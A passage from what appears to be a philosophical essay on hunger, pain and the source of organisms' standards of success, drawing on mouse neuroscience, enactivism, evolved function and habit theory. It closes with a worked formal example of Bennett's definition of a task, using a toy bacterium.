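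The AgRP findings fit this theory, because a command to search for food can end as soon as food appears, while a report that the body lacks energy would still be true then. But a forecast of the body's needs would also change when food appeared, so the findings do not favour commands over every kind of report.

Asymbolia is the main objection to Klein's theory. If pain is a command, it should motivate the person who feels it, yet asymbolia patients seem to feel pain that doesn't motivate them. Klein replies that someone can understand a command without accepting its authority, as when a civilian understands a sergeant's order but ignores it. Most people accept their body's commands because they care about keeping their body whole, and Klein thinks asymbolia patients have lost this care. Their indifference to threatening gestures supports him. A raised fist causes no pain, so a fault limited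 to pain would not explain why they ignore it.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the link between pain and action that made the theory attractive. If a command impels only someone who cares about her body, the compulsion has to include the care as well as the pain. A measure of this care that didn't depend on how patients react to danger would be useful, because without one, "lack of care" may be little more than a name for their symptoms. Commands also aren't usually unpleasant in themselves, so a command to eat would not by itself explain why Betley and colleagues' mice avoided cues associated with hunger signals.

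### When compulsions conflict

Klein treats a more intense pain as a more urgent command. Urgency matters because an animal often has several needs at once. An injured mouse should rest, but if it rests for too long it will starve.

In *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain by a Competing Need State*, Alhadeff, Su and colleagues (2018) studied the conflict between hunger and pain by injecting formalin, an irritant, into the paws of fed and food-deprived mice. Formalin causes brief acute pain, then longer-lasting pain as the tissue becomes inflamed. Hunger did not change the mice's response to the acute pain, but it greatly reduced their response to the inflammatory pain. Activating AgRP neurons also suppressed inflammatory pain. The crucial cells were the AgRP neurons that connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay for pain signals in the hindbrain. Nicholas Betley, who led the work,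 estimated that there are about 300 of them in Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain*.

It makes biological sense for hunger to affect the two kinds of pain differently. A hungry mouse can pull its paw away from something hot in less than a second, but it might miss a meal if it stopped to rest an inflamed paw. If hunger suppressed every kind of pain, the mouse might injure itself badly on the way to its food.

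The evidence in people is less clear. Wright, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, gave painful laser pulses to fourteen volunteers, once after an overnight fast and once after a large breakfast. The volunteers rated the pain lower when they were hungry, but only at first. The study is small, and it doesn't closely match the mouse result, because laser pulses cause acute pain, which hunger didn't change in the mice.

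Pain can also suppress hunger. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, activated pain-responsive neurons in mice that run from the parabrachial nucleus to the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region involved in feeding. The mice ate less often and were less willing to work for food. Pauli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Parabrachial Ntsr1 neurons modulate food intake and anxiety through a projection to the ventromedial hypothalamus*, found that activating another group of parabrachial neurons reduced eating and increased anxiety. Unpleasant stimuli activate these neurons, and Pauli and colleagues suggest that the neurons help mice refrain from eating in risky places.

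In 2025, researchers extended this picture from hunger and pain to several needs at once. Penn Today describes their work on parabrachial neurons that carry a receptor called Y1. These cells respond briefly to acute pain but keep firing during lasting pain. They also receive information about hunger, thirst and fear, so a more urgent need can weaken the pain signal. An earlier preprint, *A parabrachial hub for the prioritization of survival behavior*, reports that the chemical messenger neuropeptide Y reaches these cells from several sources and reduces responses to sustained pain. Other brain regions probably also weaken pain when another need is more urgent. *Midbrain somatostatin-expressing cells control pain-suppression during defensive states* (2026) attributes some of the suppression of pain under threat to cells in the midbrain.

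A definition of a task has to deal with the same conflicts between drives. Suppose a mouse has an inflamed paw and the only food is at the far end of the cage. Let *H* be the set of decisions that satisfy its hunger and *P* the set that satisfy its drive to avoid pain. Crossing the cage belongs to *H*, and staying still belongs to *P*. If a correct decision has to belong to both sets, none exists, because *H* ∩ *P* is empty. If it only has to belong to at least one, staying still is always correct, even if the mouse starves.

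The task therefore needs a rule for combining compulsions. One possible rule gives priority to the most urgent compulsion, which requires a way to compare the urgency of hunger with that of pain. Another scores each decision on every compulsion and adds the scores. This also requires a common scale, and because scores only rank decisions, it requires a cut-off between correct and incorrect ones. Edelman describes a third possibility, proposed by Kolodny and colleagues, in which competing processes bid for control of behaviour. Each bid uses up some of a limited resource, and a process gets some of it back when its action succeeds. In their theory, pain is the experience of the resource running down.

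Fruit flies have a simple version of such a rule. Jourjine, Mullaney and colleagues (2016) found four neurons that, when activated, make a fly consume more sugar and less water. Silencing them has the opposite effect. The neurons respond both to a hormone that reflects nutrient levels and to the concentration of the fly's body fluids, so the same four cells balance one need against the other. This can't be the fly's only rule, because a fly that is short of both food and water needs more of both.

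Bennett's formula represents an organism's compulsions as a single logical statement. That statement has to include a rule for what counts as correct when hunger and pain favour different decisions, although Bennett doesn't state the rule separately. For Alhadeff and colleagues' mice, the rule would have to depend on how hungry the mouse is and whether its pain is acute or inflammatory.

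## Where the standard of success comes from

A biologist who saw a hungry mouse pass some food without eating it would probably call this a failure. People also say that a clock has failed when it runs slow, but running slow doesn't harm the clock, and the standard comes from the people who use it to tell the time. Enactivists think the mouse's standard comes from the mouse itself. If they are right, something about the mouse makes eating the correct decision whether or not anyone is watching.

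The mouse's compulsions can't be the whole explanation, because a compulsion can be faulty. A damaged hunger signal might make the mouse eat until it became ill, and we couldn't call the signal faulty without a further standard. Philosophers and biologists have looked for that standard in an organism's production of itself, its regulation of its own survival, its evolutionary history or its habits.

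Animals that starve when they could eat are a good test of these answers. In many octopus species, the female stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, two small organs near the eyes, from females that had laid eggs. They abandoned the eggs, began eating again and lived much longer, so the fast depends on the glands and is not simply exhaustion. A person with anorexia nervosa may also keep restricting food when dangerously underweight, and a hunger striker may refuse food for a political cause.

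### Producing oneself

In the 1970s, Maturana and Varela defined living systems by autopoiesis but called them purposeless, holding that purposes exist only in observers' descriptions. Varela later changed his mind, and in *Life after Kant* (2002) he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms have purposes of their own. They took from Kant the idea that the parts of an organism produce one another, unlike the parts of a watch. They also drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that an organism exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings. A cell's own activity therefore divides the world into what keeps that activity going and what would end it.

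Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, bases a similar argument on physics. An atom is stable if nothing disturbs it. A candle flame is also fairly stable, but it goes out if it is isolated, because it needs a constant supply of fuel and air. The flame helps to keep itself going by staying hot enough to burn, vaporising wax and drawing in fresh air. Bickhard holds that a process has a function when it helps to maintain a system that, like the flame, needs maintaining, so atoms have no such functions.

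Few people would say that a draught is bad for a flame in the way that starvation is bad for a mouse. Bickhard's explanation is that a flame has only one way of keeping itself going, so it can do nothing else when the wax runs out. A bacterium can swim on or turn as the sugar around it changes. This difference is real, but it involves more than self-production, because it concerns how a system responds when things start to go wrong.

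Another problem with using self-production alone as the standard is that a system either produces itself or it doesn't. A mouse that has gone two days without food and a mouse that has just eaten are both alive, so by this standard they are doing equally well. Ignoring hunger would count as a failure only at death, when the mouse no longer exists to fail. Ranking living mice by how close they are to dying would not be enough to solve this, because an observer could rank clocks the same way by measuring the wear on their gears. The ranking also needs some connection with what the mouse itself does.

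### Adaptivity

Ezequiel Di Paolo supplied that connection in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). He began with the region of states in which an organism can survive, which Ashby marked out with essential variables. An organism is adaptive if, in some circumstances, it can regulate its states and its relation to its surroundings to avoid reaching the edge of this region. When its state is close enough to the edge, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the edge from tendencies that lead away, and acts to weaken the dangerous ones or turn them into safe ones.

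We can call the distance between the organism's state at time *t* and the edge *d*(*t*). If the edge for blood sugar is 3 millimoles per litre and a person's level drops from 5 to 4 in an hour, *d* falls from 2 to 1, a rate of change of −1 per hour. The person is still well, but will reach the edge in another hour at the same rate. An adaptive body registers the fall and counters it by releasing sugar from the liver or making the person look for food. If it succeeds, the rate of change rises to zero or above while *d* is still positive.

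Under this definition, an organism can do better or worse, because its states can be nearer to the limit or further from it, and its responses can be prompt, late or missing. It can also do badly and recover, which self-production alone did not allow for. Toughness isn't enough for adaptivity, since a seed with a thick coat may survive a frost without registering the cold or responding to it.

Barandiaran and Moreno, in *Adaptivity*, add that an adaptive organism needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the metabolism it regulates. The mouse's AgRP neurons fit this description quite well, since the sight of food can quiet them before the mouse's energy supply has changed. Because the decoupling lets this signal change before the mouse's need does, the signal can also be wrong.

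Di Paolo can distinguish an organism from a thermostat, which also registers and corrects a drift in temperature, because a person sets the thermostat's limits and a cold room doesn't threaten its existence. In his account, adaptivity supplements self-production by supplying degrees of success, but death is still the limit.

For the person with anorexia, this gives a sensible result. She is moving towards the limit, and her starvation is bad for her body even if she thinks she is doing well. The octopus is a harder case. By the standard of her own survival, she fails for weeks, and the females without optic glands do better. If we accept this and say that brooding is bad for octopuses, then an octopus that leaves her eggs to go hunting hasn't failed at anything, yet most biologists would say that something had gone wrong with her.

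### A simulated cell that responds to its own metabolism

In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) tested how little a cell needs to act on its own condition. (Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals.) Their simulated cells have no sensors for anything outside them. Each cell contains a catalyst that uses an energy source and a raw material to make more of itself. The catalyst also breaks down, so the cell needs a continual supply of energy and raw material. At every step the cell either runs in a straight line or tumbles on the spot and faces a random new direction. The probability of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of catalyst, so a well-fed cell tumbles almost constantly and stays where it is, while a starved cell runs.

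Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square 200 units wide. When they placed food around one point, the cells collected there. When they also spread a second kind of food evenly over the whole square, most cells no longer gathered there, because they were already getting enough to keep tumbling. In another experiment, cells gathered at two food sources in different corners. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that stopped the cells from using one of the foods. The cells left that food's corner but stayed in the other. Cells also moved away from a poison that interfered with metabolism, even though they could not detect the poison.

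The cells' behavior also depended on their past. In one experiment they could use the food on the right of the square only after picking up a missing ingredient from a strip on the left. Cells that had been to the strip stayed with the food, while the others ran past it. In the last experiment, two nutrients increased in different directions and a toxin was concentrated in one area. The cells collected where the mixture as a whole let their metabolism run well, rather than where either nutrient was most plentiful.

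Egbert and colleagues contrast this with movement that ignores metabolism, in which receptors for particular chemicals control the swimming. Such a cell would keep swimming towards a food it could no longer use. They argued for the contrast without simulating these cells, but real bacteria provide some evidence. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolise and is not attracted to some that it can. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, blocking the metabolism of an attractant ends the attraction to that chemical only. *E. coli* may use both methods, since later researchers saw it swim towards glycerol, a food that had not attracted it in Adler's work.

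Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, simulated movement guided by a cell's metabolism and movement guided by outside chemicals. In its simplest form, each failed to prolong survival in certain situations, and a simple switch was enough to combine the two. One might expect these failures, since a cell that responds only to its metabolism can't avoid a poison until the poison has begun to affect it, and one that responds only to outside chemicals can't detect whether it needs them.

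The 2010 model shows that acting on one's own condition takes very little machinery, but it is weaker evidence about where standards come from. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that the catalyst doesn't strictly have to make more of itself for the cells to gather at food, and that a simpler reaction could produce much of the same behaviour. So we can't infer from the behaviour that the cell produces itself, or that anything is good or bad for it. The cell also responds to how much catalyst it has, not to whether the amount is falling, so it meets Di Paolo's definition only loosely. In a later version, one extra reactant let the cells climb gradients.

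The researchers also chose how the catalyst affects tumbling. Suppose they had reversed the link, so that well-fed cells ran and starved cells tumbled. These cells would have the same metabolism and need the same food, but they would leave food when they found it and stay where there was none. The need for food makes staying near it correct, but it doesn't explain why a cell stays. Natural selection is the usual explanation for this kind of helpful link in living bacteria.

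### Evolved function

In 1984, the philosopher Ruth Millikan based a theory of function on natural selection. Roughly, the function of a biological part is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that helped their bearers reproduce, and so helps explain why the part exists now. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so we can say it is failing. Similarly, hunger exists because it made earlier animals eat. When a starving mouse ignores food, a mechanism in the mouse is not doing what it evolved to do.

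Evolved function is a better standard than survival for judging the brooding octopus. If mothers that stopped eating and guarded their eggs left more surviving young, her glands are doing what they evolved to do, and she succeeds even though she dies. An octopus that leaves her eggs to hunt fails. Anorexia counts as a malfunction, unless self-starvation once brought some advantage, as a few researchers have suggested on rather thin evidence. The hunger striker is a more difficult case, because it's hard to name any mechanism in her that has broken down.

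Hutto and Myin's view of the bacterium modifies Millikan's theory, keeping her appeal to selection but dropping her explanation of how mental states can have content that is true or false. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2014), a review of their book, Tom Froese objects that they describe basic minds as an organism's interest-driven ways of interacting with the world without explaining what makes something an organism or an interest. For example, selection could explain why a creature turns towards sugar without explaining why sugar is in its interest.

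*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), which Bennett wrote with Sean Welsh and Anna Ciaunica, also relies on natural selection. It starts from the naturally selected organism and proposes that selection favours systems that pursue two kinds of goals: keeping the body stable and reproducing. This accounts for the origin of drives, which Bennett and Maruyama had left unexplained. It also means that an organism's task can include decisions that shorten its life, as the octopus's does.

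Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, argue against the idea that evolution builds values into an organism. If a genetic program assigned positive value to food, a mutation could make it assign that value to poison instead, and poison would then be good for the mutant even while killing it. They find this absurd. Poison is bad for an organism because of the kind of system the organism is, and it could become good only if that system changed so that the organism thrived on it.

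The argument works against anyone who thinks that whatever an organism is driven towards is good for it, so it would also rule out treating compulsions as the final standard. It doesn't work against Millikan, because on her theory the mutant's mechanism still has its inherited function of guiding the animal to food, so it malfunctions when it guides the animal to poison.

Di Paolo and colleagues give a better example, in which a patient takes increasing doses of a drug. Eventually he tolerates a dose that would kill most people, and he would die without it. The drug has become good for him, although nothing in human evolution prepared for it. Millikan's followers can reply that mechanisms with an evolved function, such as those of learning, often give new functions to new things. That reply is less convincing here, because the body's dependence on the drug is a side effect, not something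 tolerance evolved to produce.

Bickhard argues that whether a process serves a function depends on what it contributes now, and that history explains only how the system came to exist. Philosophers often test this with an imaginary duplicate. If lightning in a swamp happened to assemble an exact copy of a mouse, the copy would have no ancestors, and on Millikan's theory its hunger would have no function. Millikan accepts this result and replies that she is explaining what functions are in the actual world, where mice have ancestors. That is a fair defence of a theory of biological function. But the copy would starve if it didn't eat, just as an ordinary mouse would, so ignoring hunger must be bad for a mouse for some reason other than its ancestry.

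The two accounts seem easier to defend together than separately. Natural selection explains why a mouse's hunger usually rises when it needs food, and adaptivity explains why the need is the mouse's own. The accounts set different standards of success for a mother octopus, whose glands serve her offspring at her expense.

### Habits

The hunger striker fits neither account well. She isn't malfunctioning, she knows she is damaging her body, and by her own standards, eating would be a failure. In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran describe a source of norms that doesn't depend directly on survival. Like a living cell, a habit lasts only as long as its own activity sustains it. Each time a smoker lights a cigarette with her coffee, she strengthens the connection between the two, which makes the next cigarette more likely. If she stops, the habit gradually fades.

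Habits also sustain one another. A coffee leads to a cigarette, the cigarette to a conversation outside with colleagues, and the conversation back to coffee. Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran think such a network can have an identity to maintain. Actions that fit the network are right by its standard, and actions that would break it up are wrong, even if the body would be better off without the network. Di Paolo and colleagues had already defined value broadly enough in 2007 to allow for this. Under their definition, a situation has value to the extent that it affects the survival of a process that sustains itself, could cease, and gives rise to an identity. Metabolism is the least controversial example of such a process, but the definition allows for others.

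This helps explain human self-starvation. In 2013 the psychiatrist Timothy Walsh proposed that dieting in anorexia begins because it is rewarding and persists because it becomes a habit. If he is right, skipping breakfast can meet the standard set by a person's routines while failing the one set by her body. This fits the reports of many patients, who experience eating as a failure. The hunger striker's refusal to eat is part of a network of commitments and activities she has built up over years. Habit can't explain the octopus's fasting, because she broods only once.

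This account risks attributing standards of success too freely. If every self-sustaining pattern had its own standard, each cigarette would be a success for the smoker, and an addict would do best by staying addicted. Defenders can reply that the standard belongs to the person's whole network of activities, so a habit that makes her lose her job, her friends and her running fails by that standard even if the habit sustains itself. This reply works for many addictions, but less well for someone who has organised her whole life around not eating, because her habits may support one another well until her body fails.

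Di Paolo and colleagues asked in 2007 what happens when metabolic and other values conflict, and left the question open. The question matters for Bennett's single statement of an organism's compulsions. Hunger and pain both serve the mouse's body, but for the hunger striker the statement would have to combine her body's needs with commitments that conflict with them. It might be more accurate to say that she has two tasks, and that eating is correct in one and incorrect in the other.

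### Machines and self-maintenance

In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Froese and Tom Ziemke accept that robots can have bodies, sense the world and adjust their movements as they go, but deny that this is enough for anything to matter to the robot. A loop of sensing and moving gives the robot regularities to exploit, but the relevant features are still relevant to the designer rather than to the robot. Their reason is that a robot remains the same robot whether or not it does anything, while an organism exists only by continuing to act.

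The designer of a can-collecting robot could reprogram it to scatter cans, and the same body would then count as succeeding at the opposite task. Nobody could replace a mouse's need for food with a need to starve and still have the same mouse. Froese and Ziemke therefore require a system with concerns of its own to produce its own identity, which they call constitutive autonomy, and to be adaptive. A robot whose goals come from simulated evolution doesn't meet these conditions, since a person wrote the scoring rule.

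A robot with a flat battery starts again when someone plugs it in, but feeding a mouse that has starved to death doesn't revive it. This difference answers the obvious objection that recharging, which many robots have to do, looks like a need of their own. A stronger objection is that natural selection is as external to the mouse as a designer is to a robot, since the mouse didn't choose its needs either. Froese and Ziemke can answer that the origin of a need matters less than what sustains it now. The mouse needs food because its tissues break down without it, whatever its ancestors were like. Someone who derives the mouse's standard from evolved function alone can't give this reply, and has less reason to think that robots are different in principle.

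Machines might also get a standard of success from habits. In 2014 Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot whose movements became more likely each time it repeated them, so that it developed self-sustaining patterns of behaviour without a metabolism. If habits can set norms by themselves, this robot may have had the beginnings of a standard. But Di Paolo and colleagues had already pointed out in 2007 that when a self-sustaining process is entirely independent of any living organism, it isn't clear for whom its values would be values.

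Rafiee and Sutton distinguish between whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether it uses its own criteria to do so. A classical planning program evaluates its own behaviour, but it checks against conditions that a programmer wrote. Rafiee and Sutton think that large language models do neither, because they learn by imitating human text and depend on external signals to assess what they produce. The claim about self-evaluation is too strong for current systems, which can test and correct the code they write. The claim about criteria is more secure, since people decided that the code should work.

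Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat living organisation as one of several possible requirements for consciousness, which is a different matter from having a standard of success. They distinguish five levels of organisation on which consciousness might depend, from outward behaviour to the organism and its relation to its environment. Their illustrative estimates for current language models run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, though they warn that this is not an empirical range. The result depends as much on which level someone thinks is critical as on how they read the evidence.

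The same choice arises for standards of success. For someone who requires self-maintenance, even excellent performance does not give a language model its own standard of success, because the model goes on existing whether its answers are right or wrong. A program that had to earn the money for its own computing, and stopped running when it failed, would depend on its own activity to some extent. But anyone who had kept a copy could restart it, as with the robot and its battery.

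## The formal definition of an organism's task, with a worked example

*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) defines a task using states of the world, facts about those states and combinations of facts. The example here is a simplified bacterium, which is invented and doesn't come from Bennett's papers. As the cell moves, the sugar concentration around it is always either rising or falling, and the cell is always either running straight ahead or turning.

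### States, facts and statements

The world is a set of states, Φ, one of which is the present state. Bennett does not say what a state contains and requires only that states differ from one another. The bacterium's world has four states: sugar rising while the cell runs, rising while it turns, falling while it runs, and falling while it turns.

A declarative program is either true or false in each state. Formally, it is a function *p*: Φ → {true, false}, and *P* is the set of all such functions. The name is confusing because a declarative program doesn't run, and "fact" is closer to what Bennett means. Let *g* be true when sugar is rising, *f* when it is falling, *r* when the cell is running and *t* when it is turning. With four states, *P* contains 2⁴ = 16 programs, including these four and one that is true only when the cell turns while sugar is rising.

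A body can register or bring about only some of the facts in *P*. Its vocabulary, *v*, is a finite subset of *P*. For Bennett, *v* represents the organism's brain, body and local surroundings. The bacterium starts with *v* = {*g*, *f*, *r*, *t*}. Because *v* includes the surroundings, we don't have to decide whether a spider's web is part of the spider, but *v* alone doesn't separate the body's contribution from that of its surroundings.

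A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true in the same state:

*L*(*v*) = {*l* ⊆ *v* : there is a state φ in Φ where every *p* in *l* is true}

The bacterium has nine statements. Four contain a single fact, and four pair a fact about sugar with a fact about movement. The ninth is the empty statement, which counts because it contains nothing that could be false. The set {*r*, *t*} is not a statement because the cell can't run and turn at once. A statement can join facts with "and" but not with "or".

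A statement in this sense is something the organism's body can make true, not a sentence in its head. The cell makes {*g*, *r*} true by running while the sugar rises. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) describes a maze robot that can turn right but not left. "Wall close, pivot left" is not one of the robot's statements, because its body cannot make it true.

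The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, including the statement itself:

*Z*(*a*) = {*b* ∈ *L*(*v*) : *a* ⊆ *b*}

For example, the extension of {*g*} consists of {*g*}, {*g*, *r*} and {*g*, *t*}. The extension of a set of statements, *Z*(*A*), is the union of its members' extensions.

### The task

In the 2023 definition, a task is a triple ⟨*S*, *D*, *M*⟩ of situations, correct decisions and models.

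*S* is a set of statements called situations. For the bacterium, *S* = {{*g*}, {*f*}}, since sugar can be rising or falling when the cell has to act.

The decisions are the statements in *Z*(*S*), so a decision repeats the situation and usually adds something to it. The bacterium has six: {*g*}, {*g*, *r*}, {*g*, *t*}, {*f*}, {*f*, *r*} and {*f*, *t*}. {*g*} and {*f*} are decisions that leave the movement open. *D* contains the correct ones:

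*D* = {*z* ∈ *Z*(*S*) : *z* is correct}

Bennett doesn't define "correct" at this point. For a bacterium that lives on sugar, let *D* = {{*g*, *r*}, {*f*, *t*}}.

*M* contains the models. A model is a statement that, added to the situations, leaves exactly the correct decisions:

*M* = {*l* ∈ *L*(*v*) : *Z*(*S*) ∩ *Z*(*l*) = *D*}

An organism attempts a task by using a statement *h* as a hypothesis. In a situation *s*, it selects a decision that contains both *s* and *h*, and it completes the task if that decision is in *D*. If *h* is a model, every decision the organism can select is correct. Otherwise, it may still be right some of the time. For example, a cell that always runs is using {*r*} as its hypothesis, which is right when sugar is rising and wrong when sugar is falling.

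The bacterium's task has no model. A model must be part of every correct decision, because otherwise it would exclude one. The two correct decisions, {*g*, *r*} and {*f*, *t*}, have no facts in common, so the only candidate is the empty statement. But the empty statement is part of every decision, so it also allows the four incorrect ones. The rule "run when sugar is rising and turn when it is falling" covers two cases, so we would need an "or" to write it as a single statement.

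The definition allows *M* to be empty, so the cell still has a task. But no statement in its vocabulary would limit it to the correct decisions in both situations.

### Adding the drive to the vocabulary

Suppose the cell's vocabulary includes one more fact, *k*, which is true when the cell is meeting its need for food. In this toy world, *k* is true exactly when either *g* and *r* both hold or *f* and *t* both hold. *k* was already one of the 16 programs in *P*, but now the cell's body can express it.

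With *v* = {*g*, *f*, *r*, *t*, *k*}, there are 16 statements, made up of the original nine and seven that contain *k*. We can now count a decision as correct if it contains *k*, and four of the ten decisions do: {*g*, *k*}, {*g*, *r*, *k*}, {*f*, *k*} and {*f*, *t*, *k*}. The decision {*g*, *k*} doesn't include running, but when sugar is rising the cell can meet its need only by running.

The task now has exactly one model, {*k*}. All four correct decisions contain *k*, and none of the other six do. The drive therefore has to be expressible in the body's own vocabulary. A biologist's knowledge of what the cell needs adds nothing to the statements that the cell's body can make true.

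The cell doesn't need a concept of food for this. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) describes a single-celled organism with a hard-wired attraction to glucose and no representation of glucose, sweetness or hunger. Similarly, *k* only has to be a physical condition of the cell. It is unrealistically simple, though, because it responds to the cell's movements immediately, while a real cell's energy supply responds with some delay.

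The example also exposes a technical problem in the definition. {*g*, *r*} and {*g*, *r*, *k*} are true in the same state, but only the second counts as correct. If we counted {*g*, *r*} and {*f*, *t*} as correct too, the task would again have no model. A later proof in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) assumes that statements true in the same states have the same extension. They do not under the written definition, because {*g*, *r*} belongs to its own extension but not to that of {*g*, *r*, *k*}. One repair is to require every statement to include all the facts in the vocabulary that follow from it. The bacterium would then have ten statements and six decisions, two of them correct, and {*k*} would still be the only model.

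### How compulsions enter the definition

Bennett introduces hunger and pain when he defines an organism, *o*, as a quintuple ⟨*v*ₒ, *e*ₒ, *s*ₒ, *n*ₒ, *f*ₒ⟩, whose members are a vocabulary, experiences, symbols, preferences and feelings. Hunger and pain are not members of the triple ⟨*S*, *D*, *M*⟩.

The definition of experiences relies on a relation between tasks. A task α is a child of a task ω, written α ⊏ ω, if its situations are some but not all of ω's situations and all its correct decisions are also correct in ω. Bennett treats the organism's whole history as a task, β. The situations of β are those in which the organism has made a decision, and its "correct" decisions are the ones the organism made. The experiences are the children of this task:

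*e*ₒ = {ω : ω ⊏ β}

A past mistake therefore counts as correct in β, so something else is needed to distinguish decisions that went well from those that went badly.

Symbols are tasks that share at least one model with an experience:

*s*ₒ = {α : *M*(α) ∩ *M*(ω) ≠ ∅ for some ω in *e*ₒ}

Bennett calls them symbols because he compares a task to the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of signs. The situation is the sign, the decision is its effect, and the model links the two for the organism. Suppose one of the bacterium's experiences includes only rising sugar, with {*g*, *k*} and {*g*, *r*, *k*} as its correct decisions. Then {*k*} is a model of both that smaller task and the full one, so the full task is one of the cell's symbols.

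The preference function, *n*ₒ: *s*ₒ → ℕ, assigns each symbol a natural number. The feeling function, *f*ₒ, assigns each symbol a statement in *L*(*v*ₒ), so feelings too must be expressible in the body's vocabulary. Bennett says that preferences arise from feelings, in which he includes reward and conscious experience, but he gives no formula for how.

When an organism meets a situation, it considers all the symbols that contain that situation, chooses the one with the highest preference, and makes a decision that fits one of that symbol's models. Preferences rank whole tasks, not decisions. They determine which task applies, and that task's *D* determines which decisions are correct.

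Bennett's preference function can decide between drives when a mouse is hungry and has an inflamed paw. Crossing the cage for food is correct in one task and staying still is correct in another, and the mouse follows the task it prefers. The function takes only the task as input, so it can't by itself favour feeding more strongly as the mouse gets hungrier. The situation can include how hungry the mouse is, so different tasks could apply at different levels of hunger, but Bennett doesn't work this out.

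### Changing one part at a time

We can change the bacterium's drive, surroundings or sensor and keep the rest of the definition as it was. The table gives the results.

| Cell | Statements | Decisions | Correct decisions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without *k* | 9 | 6 | 2 | none |
| With *k* | 16 | 10 | 4 | {*k*} |
| With *k* reversed | 16 | 10 | 4 | {*k*} |
| With *k*, unable to turn while sugar is falling | 12 | 7 | 2 | {*k*} and {*g*, *k*} |
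| With *k*, but no sugar sensor | 6 | 6 | 3 | {*k*} |

Reversing the drive makes *k* true when the cell turns in rising sugar or runs in falling sugar. The numbers stay the same, but the correct decisions are now {*g*, *k*}, {*g*, *t*, *k*}, {*f*, *k*} and {*f*, *r*, *k*}. A cell with the same sensor and actuators now does well by avoiding sugar.

If *k* means that this cell is meeting its need, sugar must be harmful to it, and avoiding sugar is sensible. But if *k* is only a signal, the cell may still need sugar and have a faulty drive that leads it to starve. The formal definition doesn't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, we need one of the standards that philosophers have proposed for living things, such as adaptivity or evolved function.

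Now suppose the surroundings change, and the cell lives in a narrow tube where it can't turn while sugar is falling. This removes one of the four states from Φ. In falling sugar the cell can now only run, which doesn't meet its need. The only correct decisions left are {*g*, *k*} and {*g*, *r*, *k*}, so the situation {*f*} has no correct decision. The cell's body and drive haven't changed, but its task is smaller. The task also has two models now, because {*g*, *k*} picks out the correct decisions just as {*k*} does.

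Without its sugar sensor, the cell's vocabulary is {*r*, *t*, *k*}, and it can no longer express the situations {*g*} and {*f*}. Only the empty situation is left, and its correct decisions are {*k*}, {*r*, *k*} and {*t*, *k*}. Running or turning is correct if it meets the cell's need, and {*k*} is still a model, but the cell can't detect which movement will meet the need. The definition therefore specifies what counts as success without guaranteeing that the organism has a means of achieving it.

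Egbert and colleagues' simulated cells also lacked outside sensors, but they found food because their metabolism at one moment affected their movement at the next. The toy bacterium can't do this because its decisions take place within a single state.

### From the 2021 versions to Stack Theory

Bennett has changed the definition several times, and one change affects how drives fit into it. In *Intensional Artificial Intelligence* (April 2021), Bennett and Maruyama defined a task using a finite set of variables, each 0 or 1. A state gave values to some or all of the variables. With one variable for sugar and one for movement, there are nine possible states, including the empty one, which correspond to the bacterium's original nine statements. Correct responses were states that satisfied "some arbitrary notion of a goal". Every situation had to be part of at least one of these goal states,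 so falling sugar in the narrow tube would not have counted as a situation.

In the 2021 version, the solution to a task was a sentence that could contain "or", so in the extreme case it could list every correct response. The bacterium's solution could then have been "rising and running, or falling and turning", without *k*. In 2023, Bennett required models to be statements in the body's own language, where facts combine only with "and". The vocabulary must include the drive because of this later requirement.

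Bennett and Maruyama's paper and Bennett's *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task* (2021) both mention drives, but neither includes them in the definition of a task.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024) reduces the triple to a pair ⟨*I*, *O*⟩ of inputs and correct outputs, renames models "correct policies", and writes the extension *Z* as *E*. Dropping the models from the definition loses no information, because the vocabulary, situations and correct decisions determine them. The paper also defines a program as the set of states in which it is true, which is equivalent to the earlier definition as a function.

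By the time of his thesis, Bennett called the wider framework Stack Theory. A Python program runs on an interpreter, which runs on hardware, and Bennett argues that hardware depends on physics in the same way. He calls each level an abstraction layer and gives it a vocabulary. A living body is one such layer.

Bennett's thesis also defines an "uninstantiated task", a purpose that isn't tied to any particular body. He starts with a task written in the vocabulary of all possible facts, *P*. A function then takes a body's vocabulary and returns the most general part of the task that the body can express. This lets him compare different bodies under the same outside pressure. For example, evolution might favour reaching food in two species, but if only one could detect sugar, their tasks would differ.

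The March 2026 revision of Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica's paper shortens the definition of an organism to a vocabulary, a viability task and a preference ordering over tasks. Feelings are no longer a separate part of the definition, and the viability task supplies the basic distinction between good and bad.

In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett (2026) proves that two facts can each be true at some point in a period without ever being true at the same time. For example, a bacterium might meet rising sugar and also run within the same ten seconds, but do all its running while the sugar is falling. A realistic version of *k* would therefore have to specify when the cell has to run as well as whether it runs.

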